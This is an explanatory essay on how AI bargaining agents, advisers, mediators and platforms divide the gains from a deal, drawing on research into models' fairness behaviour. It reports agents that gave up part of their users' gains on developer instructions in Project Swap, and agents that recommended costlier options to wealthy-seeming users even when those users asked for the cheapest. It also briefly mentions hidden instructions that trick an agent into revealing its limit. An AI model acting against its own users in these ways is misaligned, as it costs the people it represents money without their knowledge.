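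In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI warns that training models to choose which instructions to obey according to what serves the public good would leave the company "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A delegate that redistributed surplus according to a developer's theory of fairness would raise the same concern on a small scale.

Neither company's text describes how its models always behave, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may fall short of the constitution. Experimenters can also change a delegate's loyalties with a few lines of instructions. In Project Swap, where agents traded books for 201 employees, Anthropic told half of the agents to be ruthless and half to help make sure that everyone got a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while moving from Haiku to Opus gave an improvement six times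 as large. According to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report, some of the co-operative agents accepted books lower on their users' lists so that everyone could take one home. The average loss was small, but these agents gave up part of their users' gains on Anthropic's instructions, not their users'. That may be fine in an office book exchange, but people would want to know about such instructions before letting an agent negotiate their salary.

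### What Anthropic asked the lawyers

Anthropic is apparently still working out what these duties should be. In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that the company was asking law firms how lawyers advance a client's interests while respecting a fair outcome. The discussions covered haggling over goods, disputing with customer service and seeking better salary offers. 凤凰网 adds that Anthropic was studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other, and that the company declined to comment.

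The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking, and asking for advice is not the same as adopting a policy. The phrase "fair outcome" is also ambiguous. Lawyers generally owe the other side honesty about material facts, but not half of the gains. If Anthropic followed that approach, it would limit how Claude bargains and let the parties decide how to divide the gains.

According to Colliander, one idea under consideration is a document, much like a power of attorney, in which the user confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Anthropic was also considering how often an agent should consult its user, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid".

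A signed mandate could resolve much of the delegate's conflict. The seller might write, "Get the best price you can, but don't go above $500 if the buyer needs the bicycle for work." Lowering the price for such a buyer would then carry out the seller's wishes. Anthropic's researchers also compare AI agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price, and suggest that agents may need certification and a test of whether they have understood their client. That test matters here because a delegate that misunderstands its client will fail them, whether the client is generous or greedy.

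Some clients might want a rule that binds both sides. Suppose a person is equally likely to be in the strong position, gaining $160, or the weak one, gaining $40, for an average of $100. If all delegates split the surplus equally, the person gains $100 every time. If only their own delegate does, they gain $100 when strong but still $40 when weak, for an average of $70. A person could therefore support equal splits as a general rule and reasonably refuse to be the only one whose delegate follows it. People who expect to be in the strong position most of the time would lose money either way.

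### An adviser can raise the issue

An adviser avoids much of this conflict because it can suggest a more even price and let the seller decide. The American Bar Association's model rules likewise allow lawyers to bring up moral and social considerations when advising a client.

OpenAI describes a similar role for its models. Under a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model may point out overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but should avoid "substituting its own judgment". If a model predicts that the seller would regret taking so much from a neighbour, it can raise that possibility, but it shouldn't treat the prediction as the seller's decision and draft an offer of $500.

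An adviser serves its user well by pointing out the gap when the user is losing out, but it rarely knows how large the gap is. Suppose the buyer's adviser knows that the buyer would pay up to $600, but knows only that the seller's limit is between $350 and $550. At a price of $560, the buyer gains $40 and the seller gains between $10 and $210, so the seller could be anywhere from $30 behind to $170 ahead. The adviser could honestly suggest asking for a lower price, but it could not honestly tell the buyer that the deal is unfair.

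An adviser that persuades each side that it deserves more can leave the parties with no deal instead of an uneven one. Lawyers told Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* that clients who use AI often get unrealistic expectations about their claims, which makes cases harder to settle. These are the lawyers' impressions, and they may not be impartial, because their clients had also begun to second-guess them.

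The adviser's framing also matters. "You could get $560" and "$560 would leave the buyer with a fifth of the surplus" describe the same price but will probably encourage different offers. If a user asks only for the highest realistic price, the adviser should give it and keep any comment about fairness brief and separate. Repeating the comment after the user has decided would put pressure on them.

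### Does a neutral answer for the result?

A neutral mediator represents neither party, so it can propose $500 without betraying a client. Mediators have still disagreed for decades about whether they should care how a deal turns out. The classic exchange appeared in the *Vermont Law Review* in 1981.

Lawrence Susskind, a planning scholar at MIT, argued that mediators in environmental disputes should accept responsibility for making agreements as fair and stable as possible, and for seeing that the interests of people outside the negotiation are adequately protected. For example, if a mediator helps a company and a town agree on where to put a landfill, people downstream may have no say, and some of the harm may last for generations. The mediator is still partly responsible for a bad agreement even if the parties signed it.

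Joseph Stulberg, an experienced mediator, replied that this would undermine mediation. Parties confide in a mediator because the mediator isn't trying to obtain a particular result. If the company suspects that the mediator is working for the people downstream, it will stop being candid, and the mediator will be unable to help anyone. A mediator who must secure fair terms also has to decide which terms are fair, although nobody chose the mediator to do that. Stulberg still wanted mediators to be active, since they can explain each side's concerns to the other, test whether a proposal is realistic and deliver bad news.

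Professional standards in the United States are closer to Stulberg's view. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators*, which three professional bodies revised in 2005, emphasise impartiality and the parties' right to decide for themselves. They state that a mediator can't personally ensure that every choice is free and informed, but advise mediators to remind parties, where appropriate, that consulting other professionals is important.

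Susskind's case is strongest when a deal affects people who aren't there, and most bicycle sales don't. For an ordinary bargain between two people, Stulberg's worry about trust carries more weight. But an AI neutral may not be able to do what Stulberg asks if its job is to draft the deal. When it finds an extra $30 for Carla and Dev, any proposal has to divide the money somehow. It could stay closer to Stulberg's ideal by asking the two to choose a rule for dividing new value before it looks for any, or by showing them several drafts with different divisions. A hidden rule is also harder to excuse in an AI, because one model's default could affect millions of disputes, while a human mediator's habits affect a few hundred.

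Correction can also reveal confidential information. Suppose the buyer and seller each tell the neutral their true limits, and the buyer knows that it always proposes the midpoint. If it proposes $500, the buyer can work out the seller's limit, *S*, from

500 = (600 + *S*)/2, so *S* = $400.

The buyer could then reject the proposal and offer $405. Human mediators face this risk too, but an exact formula lets a party make the inference exactly. A neutral that uses such a formula should either end the bargaining with its proposal or make the number less precise. It also shouldn't warn one party that they are getting a bad deal if it knows this only from what the other party told it in confidence.

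### A platform sets the rules for both sides

A platform can write rules for every delegate that trades on it, so it doesn't have to ask one client to make a sacrifice that others refuse. It may also have records of thousands of deals, which it can use to find consistent gaps. The platform is therefore best placed to correct an unfair advantage, but it usually has its own financial interest.

Uber's pricing illustrates the conflict. One system sets what the passenger pays and what the driver earns, and each of them sees only one figure. A platform in this position could equalise both sides' gains and still keep most of the surplus. If it charged the bicycle's buyer $590 and paid the seller $410, each would gain $10 and the utility gap would be zero, but the platform would take the other $180. Any fairness report from a platform should therefore include the platform's own share of the surplus.

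Manchon and co-authors suggest that people may also judge platforms more harshly than markets. They cite the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who observed that market prices are easier to bear because nobody sets them. When software sets the price, people have someone to complain to. A platform can't avoid this by refusing to correct anything, because it has still chosen which models people may use and what each side can find out.

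Correcting too much carries legal risks. The US Justice Department sued RealPage, which makes software that landlords use to set rents, alleging that it took part in coordination among them. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would bar RealPage from feeding its models competitors' current nonpublic data. A platform that collected every seller's private limit and steered them all towards a "fair" price might face similar legal questions, even if its operators meant well.

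Less intrusive rules would deal with much of the problem. A platform could offer everyone the same delegate, publish how much each type of user gains on average, and ban deception and hidden instructions that trick another agent into revealing its limit. It could also offer an equal split that applies only when both parties choose it, so each delegate would have its client's permission. But people who expected to get more than half would have little reason to choose it, so the option would probably go unused in the deals with the largest gaps.

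## What do language models already treat as fair?

If nobody tells an AI system how to divide the gains, the division depends on tendencies its language model learned in training. Researchers have studied these tendencies by asking models to divide goods, split sums of money and shop on people's behalf. Some tendencies are strong, but they vary between models and can change with the task, the wording of the prompt or the order in which the prompt lists the goods.

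### Three ideas of a fair allocation

Suppose two people have to share three goods that they can't cut up. The first person values them at 45, 20 and 35, and the second at 35, 40 and 25. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, designed this example to separate three ideas of fairness from each other and from efficiency.

Equitability requires the smallest possible difference between the best-off and worst-off person, based on how much each person values their own share. Envy-freeness requires that nobody would rather have someone else's share. Maximin requires making the worst-off person as well off as possible.

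| Aim | First person gets | Second person gets | Value to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equitability | Third good | First good | 35 and 35 |
| Envy-freeness | First good | Second good | 45 and 40 |
| Maximin | First good | Second and third goods | 45 and 65 |
| Largest total | First and third goods | Second good | 80 and 40 |

The equitable allocation is worse for both people than the envy-free one, and it leaves the first person wanting the second person's share. But the envy-free allocation leaves the third good unused. Envy-freeness also has an advantage over the other ideas: nobody has to compare one person's utility with another's, because each person judges both shares by their own values.

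### What models propose

Hosseini and Khanna gave four models ten problems of this kind, taken from a 2007 study by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe. They asked each model for the fairest allocation 100 times per problem and compared the models' answers with those of the people in the earlier study. The figures below are the percentages of answers that met each aim.

| | Equitable | Envy-free | Maximin | Largest total |
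|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30.7 | 43.8 | 34.4 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 40.9 | 33.3 | 24.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.7 | 51.1 | 24.1 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.9 | 38.6 | 14.4 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.5 | 25.8 | 13.6 | 36.2 |

One problem had 28 envy-free allocations and only one perfectly equal one, so an envy-free answer was much easier to find. These figures therefore don't show that people care more about avoiding envy than about equality. Comparing people with models is safer, and people chose equitable allocations more than three times as often as any of the models.

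The difference was especially clear when money could make the outcomes equal. In one problem, three people could receive goods worth 45, 40 and 45 to them, with 5 units of money left to hand out. Giving the money to the second person leaves everyone with 45. About 55% of people proposed this, compared with 8% of GPT-4o's answers, 2% of Gemini's and none of Claude's or Llama's. Giving the money to the third person would instead prevent envy, because that person values the first person's good at 50. About 13% of people proposed this, compared with 4% of Gemini's answers and none of the other models'. The models usually achieved neither equality nor envy-freeness, so they weren't giving up equality to prevent envy.

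GPT-4o did better on further problems in which one allocation was equal, envy-free and efficient, but the other models rarely found that allocation. When everyone had identical tastes, these other models split the money equally. Suppose two people both value a lamp at $30 and a chair at $20, and have $10 to share. Giving all the money to whoever gets the chair leaves each person with $30 in total value, while splitting it equally leaves the person with the lamp $10 ahead. This is a worrying mistake for a system that bargains, since bargainers usually adjust the price to compensate someone for a worse share.

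All these prompts asked for the fairest allocation. When Hosseini and Khanna asked instead for the "most desirable" allocation, for one acceptable to all, or just for "an allocation", every model tended to maximise the total. In the example with two people, that would give them 80 and 40. A neutral that nobody has told to be fair might therefore lean towards the utilitarian solution.

### Choosing is easier than proposing

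GPT-4o and Claude behaved very differently once they could choose from a menu of four or five allocations. GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal allocation more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude picked it more than 70% of the time in every problem except the one with money. Gemini and Llama still hardly ever picked it.

Hosseini and Khanna then offered the models only unequal options, with gaps of 20 to 72 points. GPT-4o chose the smallest gap 89% of the time and Claude 73%, while Gemini chose the largest gap 93% of the time and Llama 73%.

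GPT-4o and Claude evidently had some tendency to favour equality but often failed to construct an equal allocation. Their explanations suggest this was because they tended to hand out goods one at a time to whoever valued them highly, which can produce a large total value or an envy-free result but rarely an equal one. Choosing from a menu of allocations removes that difficulty, though the menu may also draw attention to equality. A model acting as a mediator could therefore divide the gains differently when it writes one draft than when it chooses among several.

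### Newer models judging their own share

The four models date from 2024, and newer ones are much better at this kind of calculation. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, on a different task. Each model played one of four pirates dividing ten pieces of treasure and judged its own share. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 150 people who answered the same questions.

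The models were stricter than people about shares that were proportional, meaning worth at least a quarter of the treasure to the pirate who got them, or that met one of two looser standards. When participants could see only their own share, people accepted 80% of these shares and GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 33%. When they could see everyone's shares, people accepted 86% and GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 19%. But most models accepted envy-free shares more often than people did.

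*Outraged AI* (2025) found similar strictness in older models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, when they could pay to punish an unfair split. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models' punishment jumped as soon as the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14 and then stayed high, and cost generally affected it less than it affected people's punishment.

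Models tolerate inequality when they divide things among others but reject slightly poor shares of their own. Envy-freeness partly reconciles these results, because the 2024 models met it more often than any other fairness idea and the newer models accepted it most readily. But Han and colleagues did not test equitability, so we don't know whether newer models still neglect equal gains when they propose a division.

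The question also affected which standard the models used. Han and colleagues used another model to classify the written reasoning of three models. When the question was whether a share was acceptable, the reasoning mostly compared it with a proportional share or with what others had. It mostly focused on the model's own payoff when the question was whether the model wanted to swap, unless the allocation was envy-free. Across the wider group, when a swap that left both sides at least as well off was available, models took one over 80% of the time and people did so less than half the time. Most models never accepted a swap that helped someone else but left themselves worse off, though many people did.

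### Offers in the ultimatum game

When two people divide a sum of money, an even split is equitable, envy-free and maximin. Games with money therefore can't show which of these standards a model follows, but they measure its generosity.

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models play the ultimatum game for sums from $10 to $10,000. The models chose how much to offer as proposers and named the smallest share they would accept as responders. Human proposers typically offer a little over 40% of the sum.

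| Model | Average share offered | Average minimum accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Two models gave away more than half on average. Most models offered a smaller share as the stakes rose. Each tenfold increase in stakes lowered the smaller Llama's offer by about 13 percentage points and DeepSeek's by about 5. GPT-5 mini's offers hardly changed, and Gemma's rose.

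Offers also depended on who was playing. DeepSeek offered about 27 percentage points more to a human responder than to an AI one, while Gemma offered about 24 points less. The larger Llama offered 44% on average, but in a $10 game against another AI, it offered about 92% when playing for itself and about 20% when advising a person.

The models' explanations for their largest offers mostly concern the risk of rejection, although Araujo and Uhlig label these offers altruistic. In one answer, Mistral advised a person to keep $1 of $10 and offer an AI responder the other $9 so that it would be more likely to accept. This is poor advice even for someone who worries about rejection, because keeping $1 for certain is better than asking for $5 only if the responder has less than a 20% chance of accepting an even split. In the abstract of a revised version, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the largest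 offers reflect acceptance risk. They had also warned that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its offer.

The dictator game is a better test because the other player can't reject the offer, so a proposer who gives only to avoid rejection should give nothing. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, compared ten models' offers in this game and the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse. Like people, five of the models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, offered more in the ultimatum game. DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing in the dictator game. The other five, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more in the dictator game, which neither the risk of rejection nor a fixed idea of fairness would explain. The risk of rejection may therefore account for some models' generosity but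 not for all of it.

### How stable are these habits?

Language models most often split evenly in dictator games. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, ran the game on eight models and found that most centred on 50–50, while people give away about 28% on average. DeepSeek and Claude barely moved from an even split when the amounts and units changed. Gemini was much less stable, and gave away far more when the prompt used "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin". Some models also became more generous when the researchers replaced a short system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) with the longer one DeepSeek uses for its own assistant.

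Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, studied models that anyone can download and run, and used a standard formula to measure how strongly they avoid inequality:

utility = own money − *α* × amount behind − *β* × amount ahead.

Here *α* measures the dislike of having less than the other player and *β* the dislike of having more. A dictator who is ahead and gives away $1 narrows the gap by $2, so giving is worthwhile whenever *β* is above 0.5, and the dictator will keep giving until the split is even. Cook and colleagues estimate higher inequality aversion in most of the models than is typical of people in experiments.

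But the models became more self-interested when Cook and colleagues disguised the task, for example by presenting it as a currency exchange. Selling a bicycle is much more like an exchange than like a request to share $10, so a model that reliably splits a gift of money might not split the surplus from a sale. The lopsided deals between copies of the same model in AgenticPay are another reason to doubt that it would.

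Language models sometimes divide the same goods differently when only the answer format or the order of the goods changes. When Hosseini and Khanna required answers in a fixed data format, Claude's most common allocation changed in seven of the ten problems and GPT-4o's in three. Under that format, Gemini gave the same allocation 99 times out of 100 in one problem, but gave that allocation only seven times after the researchers listed the goods in a different order.

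The way an offer is presented can also affect whether a model accepts it. Binkyte (2025), in *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had one AI agent offer another splits such as 6 to 4, varying the politeness of the message and the quality of the explanation. Both affected whether the second agent accepted an otherwise identical split. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), prompts designed to induce sadness or disgust made the model Qwen3 reject more unfair offers, as those emotions do in people. A delegate that responds in these ways could accept a worse price because the other side phrased it well.

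The evidence on language is less clear. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) compares ultimatum games in English, Hindi, Gujarati and Punjabi. With one version of the prompt, language had a statistically significant effect on the second player's payoff but not on the first's. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) finds large differences between languages in a co-operation game, but its Arabic and Chinese prompts also worded the objective differently, so language may not be the cause.

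Giving a model a persona, or character to adopt, has had mixed effects. When told that it cared about equality, GPT-4o produced the equal allocation only about 17% of the time, and the other 2024 models did worse. Han and colleagues found that generous or selfish personas rarely changed how willing newer models were overall to call a share fair. By contrast, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models broadly follow the preferences a persona specifies, both in games and when asked directly, though some depart from them more than others. The results may differ partly because working out an equal allocation is harder than choosing between payoffs.

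### Acting on a user's wealth

In all these experiments, the task was explicitly to divide something. A personal assistant can also affect who gains from a purchase by choosing what to recommend, even when nothing in the task mentions division.

Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, ran 325,000 trials in which 13 AI agents recommended flights, health insurance and graduate programmes to fictional users. The requests, options and prices were the same for every user. Only the personal information available to the agent, such as a profile or an email inbox, differed. Eight of the agents consistently recommended more expensive options to users who appeared wealthy. The gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.8, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance, compared with $92 and $122 for GPT-5.5.

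Some of this could be good service, since a wealthy traveller may well prefer a better seat. But that doesn't explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash, when asked for the cheapest flight, recommended flights that averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poorer ones. With the same request, the gap shrank to about $20 for GPT-5 and Opus 4.8. Setting a maximum price in dollars brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini, so a price limit seems to work better than asking for the cheapest flight.

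Hiding the users' financial information also removed most of the gap. Hiding other details, such as their jobs, did not, and sometimes widened it, because the agents could still find signs of wealth elsewhere. In flight searches where the agents had a full inbox but no profile, about a third of the gap remained on average. GPT-5 nano, however, found the same financial information and made little use of it, so steering isn't inevitable.

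The experiment shows that models act on wealth without being asked, but it isn't evidence that they have a considered view of fairness. Someone who thought the rich should pay more would want the money to help somebody poorer, whereas here it would go to an airline or an insurer. More likely, the models were estimating what each user could comfortably afford. Priyanshu and colleagues also caution that they measured prices, not how satisfied real users would have been. In a bargain, a delegate that made the same kind of estimate from the bicycle buyer's investment statements might treat $590 as a good price and stop haggling, which would give the seller nearly all of the surplus.

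### Can a model hold a fairness norm?

Inconsistency alone doesn't prove that models have no norm, because people are inconsistent too. In Han and colleagues' comparison, people treated 73% of shares as fair when asked if the share was acceptable, but only 31% when asked if they would rather swap. People also offer more when the other side can refuse, which is a sensible reason to change an offer, unlike the order of a list or the abbreviation of a currency.

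Researchers disagree about how much to read into the patterns. In *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025) attribute their models' behaviour in ultimatum games to the prompts rather than to genuine motives. Binkyte sets motives aside and argues that an agent can act fairly without believing in justice. For someone deciding whether to use a delegate, conduct is what matters, but it has to be reliable in the situation the delegate will face.

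By that standard, some models have local fairness habits. Claude and DeepSeek split small sums evenly in dictator games whatever the currency, and most recent models readily accept an envy-free share. There is much less evidence of a general norm that applies to both sides of a bargain and carries over between tasks. The larger Llama would offer another AI 92% of $10, yet on average it would accept 10% itself. GPT-4o preferred equal allocations when choosing from a menu but seldom proposed them. A model's even split of $10 is therefore a poor predictor of the price it would accept for a bicycle. A builder who wants a particular division should specify it and test the system on actual sales.

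## Would correction impose a disputed idea of equality?

A builder who programs a system to split the surplus equally has also chosen a theory of fairness for the people who use it, and some of them will hold a different one. The objection has five steps:

1. People reasonably disagree about what makes a bargain fair.
2. A system that equalises gains acts on one of the competing answers.
3. The system's users haven't agreed to that answer.
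4. Nobody should settle a disagreement of this kind for other people without their agreement.
5. Therefore, the system shouldn't equalise gains.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) raise the same worry about AI in general in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*. They warn that building one moral theory into technology used across a whole society "risks unacceptable forms of value imposition".

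The fourth step is the easiest to challenge. Governments often impose disputed ideas of fairness, such as minimum wages, which some citizens consider unjust. But voters can replace a government, which gives it an authority that a company adjusting prices through its software lacks. Rules against fraud also bind people who never agreed to them, but hardly anyone objects, because almost every view of fair bargaining condemns fraud such as lying about a bicycle's brakes. The objection is therefore strongest when people disagree deeply about what is fair and can't easily see or refuse the correction.

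### Rival accounts of a fair bargain

A simple argument for equal gains is that the bicycle's seller and buyer are equally necessary to the $200 surplus, since neither can produce any of it alone. If neither has done anything else to earn a larger share, it is hard to find a reason to give one of them more.

People who prefer proportional shares think that what each party brings should also count. Suppose Elena earns $300 a day working alone, Farid earns $100, and together they can earn $600, a surplus of $200. Equal sharing gives each of them $100 of the surplus on top of their solo earnings. Proportional sharing divides the surplus in the ratio of their solo earnings, so Elena gets $150 of it and Farid gets $50.

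| | Elena | Farid | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | $300 | $100 | $200 | 3 to 1 |
| Equal sharing | $400 | $200 | $200 | 2 to 1 |
| Proportional sharing | $450 | $150 | $300 | 3 to 1 |

In the 1970s, the French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm called equal sharing "leftist" and proportional sharing "rightist", and he applied the same labels to measures of inequality. Developing Economics' *Unequal inequalities revisited* (2017) explains that a leftist measure stays the same when everyone's income rises by the same amount, while a rightist measure stays the same when all incomes rise by the same percentage. *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare* reports that most researchers prefer the rightist kind. Elena can rightly complain that equal sharing erodes her lead by a rightist measure, and Farid can rightly complain that proportional sharing widens it by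 a leftist one.

Mathematics doesn't settle the choice between equal and proportional sharing. In *Equal or proportional division of a surplus, and other methods* (1987), the economist Hervé Moulin set out four conditions that, taken together, only these two methods meet. One, like Kalai's step-by-step condition, is that dividing the surplus in stages must not change the result. If Elena and Farid share out $100 and then use their new incomes as the starting point for sharing the other $100, equal sharing still gives $400 and $200, and proportional sharing still gives $450 and $150. Since both methods meet all four conditions, the conditions give no reason to prefer either one. In *Equal versus proportional sharing* (2013), Moulin writes that the question of distribution in such problems has "no obvious answer".

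Proportional sharing is harder to apply to the bicycle, because someone has to decide what each party brings. If the seller brings a bicycle worth $400 and the buyer brings $600, the seller should get 40% of the surplus, which makes the price $480. If everything they own counts, and the seller has $8,000 to the buyer's $650, the seller should get about 92% of the surplus, which makes the price $585.

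Robert Nozick rejected every formula of this kind in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his best-known example, a million basketball fans each drop an extra 25 cents into a box for the star player Wilt Chamberlain, making him $250,000 richer. If the fans had a right to their money and gave it freely, Nozick thinks nobody can complain about the result, and keeping incomes equal would mean constantly interfering with people's choices. On this view, the $560 price is just if the seller rightfully owned the bicycle and nobody used force or fraud, however large the utility gap. Nozick did accept that past injustices in how people came to own things may need correcting.

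Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that what matters is whether each person has enough, not whether everyone has the same. He imagined ten people who each need five units of a medicine to survive, with only 40 units available. If each person got four units, everyone would die, but giving five units each to eight people could save those eight. On Frankfurt's view, the buyer's position after the bicycle sale matters more than how the surplus is divided, so a buyer who can still pay the rent has no complaint about gaining $40 when the seller gains $160.

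Luck egalitarians want to correct disadvantages that people didn't choose. G. A. Cohen defended a version of this view in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989). Moulin (2016), in *Fair Division of Manna*, states the general idea that differences call for compensation when people aren't responsible for them, and for reward or penalty when they are. A buyer who had the weaker delegate by chance would have a claim to compensation, but a buyer who turned down a free upgrade would not. Choice can be hard to tell from luck, for instance when someone picks the cheap delegate because they are short of money. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Elizabeth Anderson objected that such a policy requires intrusive and demeaning judgements about people's lives. A bargaining system that followed it would have to ask buyers why they had a bad delegate.

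These views can disagree about a single sale. Suppose the buyer is a well-paid dentist who chose a weak delegate to save a few dollars. Nozick, Frankfurt and a luck egalitarian would all leave the price at $560, and only someone committed to equal gains would insist on $500. A system that always moved the price to $500 would therefore apply a rule that several serious theories reject.

### How much do people disagree?

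Philosophers disagree about what is fair, and *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (Cappelen, Hole and colleagues, 2007) examines whether other people do too. In its experiment, 96 business students in Norway each received 300 kroner, about $50, and decided how much to invest. Chance determined whether a student's investments doubled or quadrupled. The students then met in pairs, anonymously and online, and each proposed how to divide what the two had produced.

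Suppose one student invests 200 kroner and quadruples it to 800, while the other invests 100 and doubles it to 200. Three ideals of fairness imply different ways to divide the total of 1,000 kroner.

| Ideal | Rule | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 500 | 500 |
| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to what each invested | 667 | 333 |
| Libertarian | Each keeps what they produced | 800 | 200 |

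Cappelen and colleagues estimate that 43.5% of the students were strict egalitarians, 38.1% liberal egalitarians and 18.4% libertarians. They inferred these shares with a statistical model because most students also favoured themselves. The average offer was 27% of the total, and 75 of the 96 students offered less than any of the three ideals would require. So the exact percentages are uncertain, but even such similar students didn't share one idea of fairness.

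Self-interest is less of a problem when people divide money between others. In *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020) recruited 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Norwegians. Each participant saw two online workers, one due to get $6 and the other nothing, and could redistribute the money. When a lottery had decided who would get the $6, 53.5% of Americans and 78.4% of Norwegians split it equally. When it was due to go to the more productive worker, only 15.3% of Americans and 35.6% of Norwegians did.

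The researchers estimate from these choices that 29.4% of Americans and 13.8% of Norwegians were libertarians, who accepted inequality whether it came from luck or productivity. Egalitarians, who accepted neither kind, made up 15.3% of Americans and 35.6% of Norwegians. Meritocrats, who accepted inequality from productivity but not from luck, were the largest group in both countries, at 37.5% in the United States and 42.5% in Norway. The two countries differed more from each other than conservatives differed from other people within either country.

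*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment that the same research group later ran with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. The paper appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in September 2026. Participants could leave the $6 bonus with one worker, move a quarter of it, or split it equally. The researchers scored an equal split as 0 and leaving everything with the winner as 1. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*, the average was 0.366 when luck decided the bonus and 0.678 when performance did. The average for luck rose only to 0.417 when redistribution destroyed part of the money, so people who want equality are apparently willing to give up some money for it.

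The countries disagreed mainly about luck. Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* reports that Norwegians accepted the least inequality in the experiment and Chinese participants the most. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?* adds that most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains that came from luck. When AI delegates bargain, the advantage of having the better model is often a matter of luck, as it was in Project Deal. A company that removed such advantages by default would probably please most of its Norwegian users and could well annoy many of its Chinese users.

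These studies are only indirect evidence about bargaining, since the participants divided pay between strangers and did not negotiate. People may accept a lopsided price that two adults negotiated even if they would reject the same split from a lottery. But they may also disagree less about some bargains than the studies suggest. Cappelen and colleagues consider an equal split of a windfall fairly uncontroversial, and the surplus from a bicycle sale is a little like a windfall because it comes from a difference in tastes, not from anyone's work. Disagreement is more likely if the seller has spent a weekend repairing the bicycle.

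Surveys also can't show that every view is reasonable. But each view has many supporters, and their political positions reflect it. *Fairness and Support for Redistribution* (Harrs and Sterba, 2025) found that egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians in the United States and five European countries differ widely in their support for taxes and transfers. The first step of the objection therefore looks sound.

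### Is leaving the price alone neutral?

Supporters of correction reply that no design is neutral. If a system leaves the price at $560, the seller keeps $60 that another design would have moved to the buyer. Someone has also decided which models the parties can use and how those models behave by default, and that default behavior reflects particular ideas of fairness. Even Singh, who wanted his forecasting model to reproduce existing gaps "without enforcing an exogenous egalitarian bias", had to decide that existing gaps were the right standard.

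This reply is right about effects but not necessarily about aims. A referee who applies the same rules to both football teams hasn't taken the stronger team's side, even though that team will usually win. Similarly, a platform that gives both parties the same delegate and then leaves them alone hasn't tried to help sellers, even if sellers end up doing better.

Opponents of correction add that leaving a deal alone is morally different from changing it. If the system stays out, the parties are responsible for the $560, but if it steps in, its designer shares responsibility for the $500. Most people make the same kind of distinction in other cases, such as between declining to give a stranger $60 and taking $60 from someone else to give to the stranger.

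The distinction is convincing for an adviser consulted after the parties have settled on a price. It is much less convincing for a company that gave the seller a better delegate than the buyer's, because that company helped produce the $560. It hardly applies to a neutral that drafts the contract, because there is no deal to leave alone until the neutral writes one.

In *The Myth of Ownership* (2002), Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel similarly argue that income before tax can't serve as a neutral starting point, because nobody would have it without a legal system that taxes pay for. People still tend to think of that income as theirs, and of tax as taking some of it away. Likewise, when delegates make all the offers on a marketplace, the uncorrected price depends on rules that the marketplace wrote. The comparison works less well for two people haggling in a driveway with a little advice from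 their phones.

Even on the marketplace, this argument removes only the presumption in favour of $560. It gives no reason to prefer $500 to $480 or $585, the prices that two versions of proportional sharing recommend. A platform whose own rules produced the gap can't claim that it did nothing, but the impossibility of neutrality doesn't justify equal gains, so the platform still needs an argument for whichever rule it chooses. The charge of imposition remains strong against a system that enters a bargain from outside and quietly moves the price.

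### One norm for very many bargains

The objection also gets stronger as a system handles more bargains. If one supplier's delegates moved the price by $60 in each of ten million sales a year, they would shift $600 million a year between people who had never voted on it. Human agents have different ideas of fairness, so their mistakes partly offset each other, whereas a single supplier's mistake would push every sale the same way.

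The people who set the norm may also be unrepresentative. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) reports that richer people tend to be more meritocratic than poorer people in the same country, so well-paid developers might build in a norm that many of their users don't share. *Great Plains, Few Peaks* (Bechert and Osberg, 2026) finds that beliefs about fair differences in pay vary within countries as well as between them, so many people would disagree even with a norm set for their own country.

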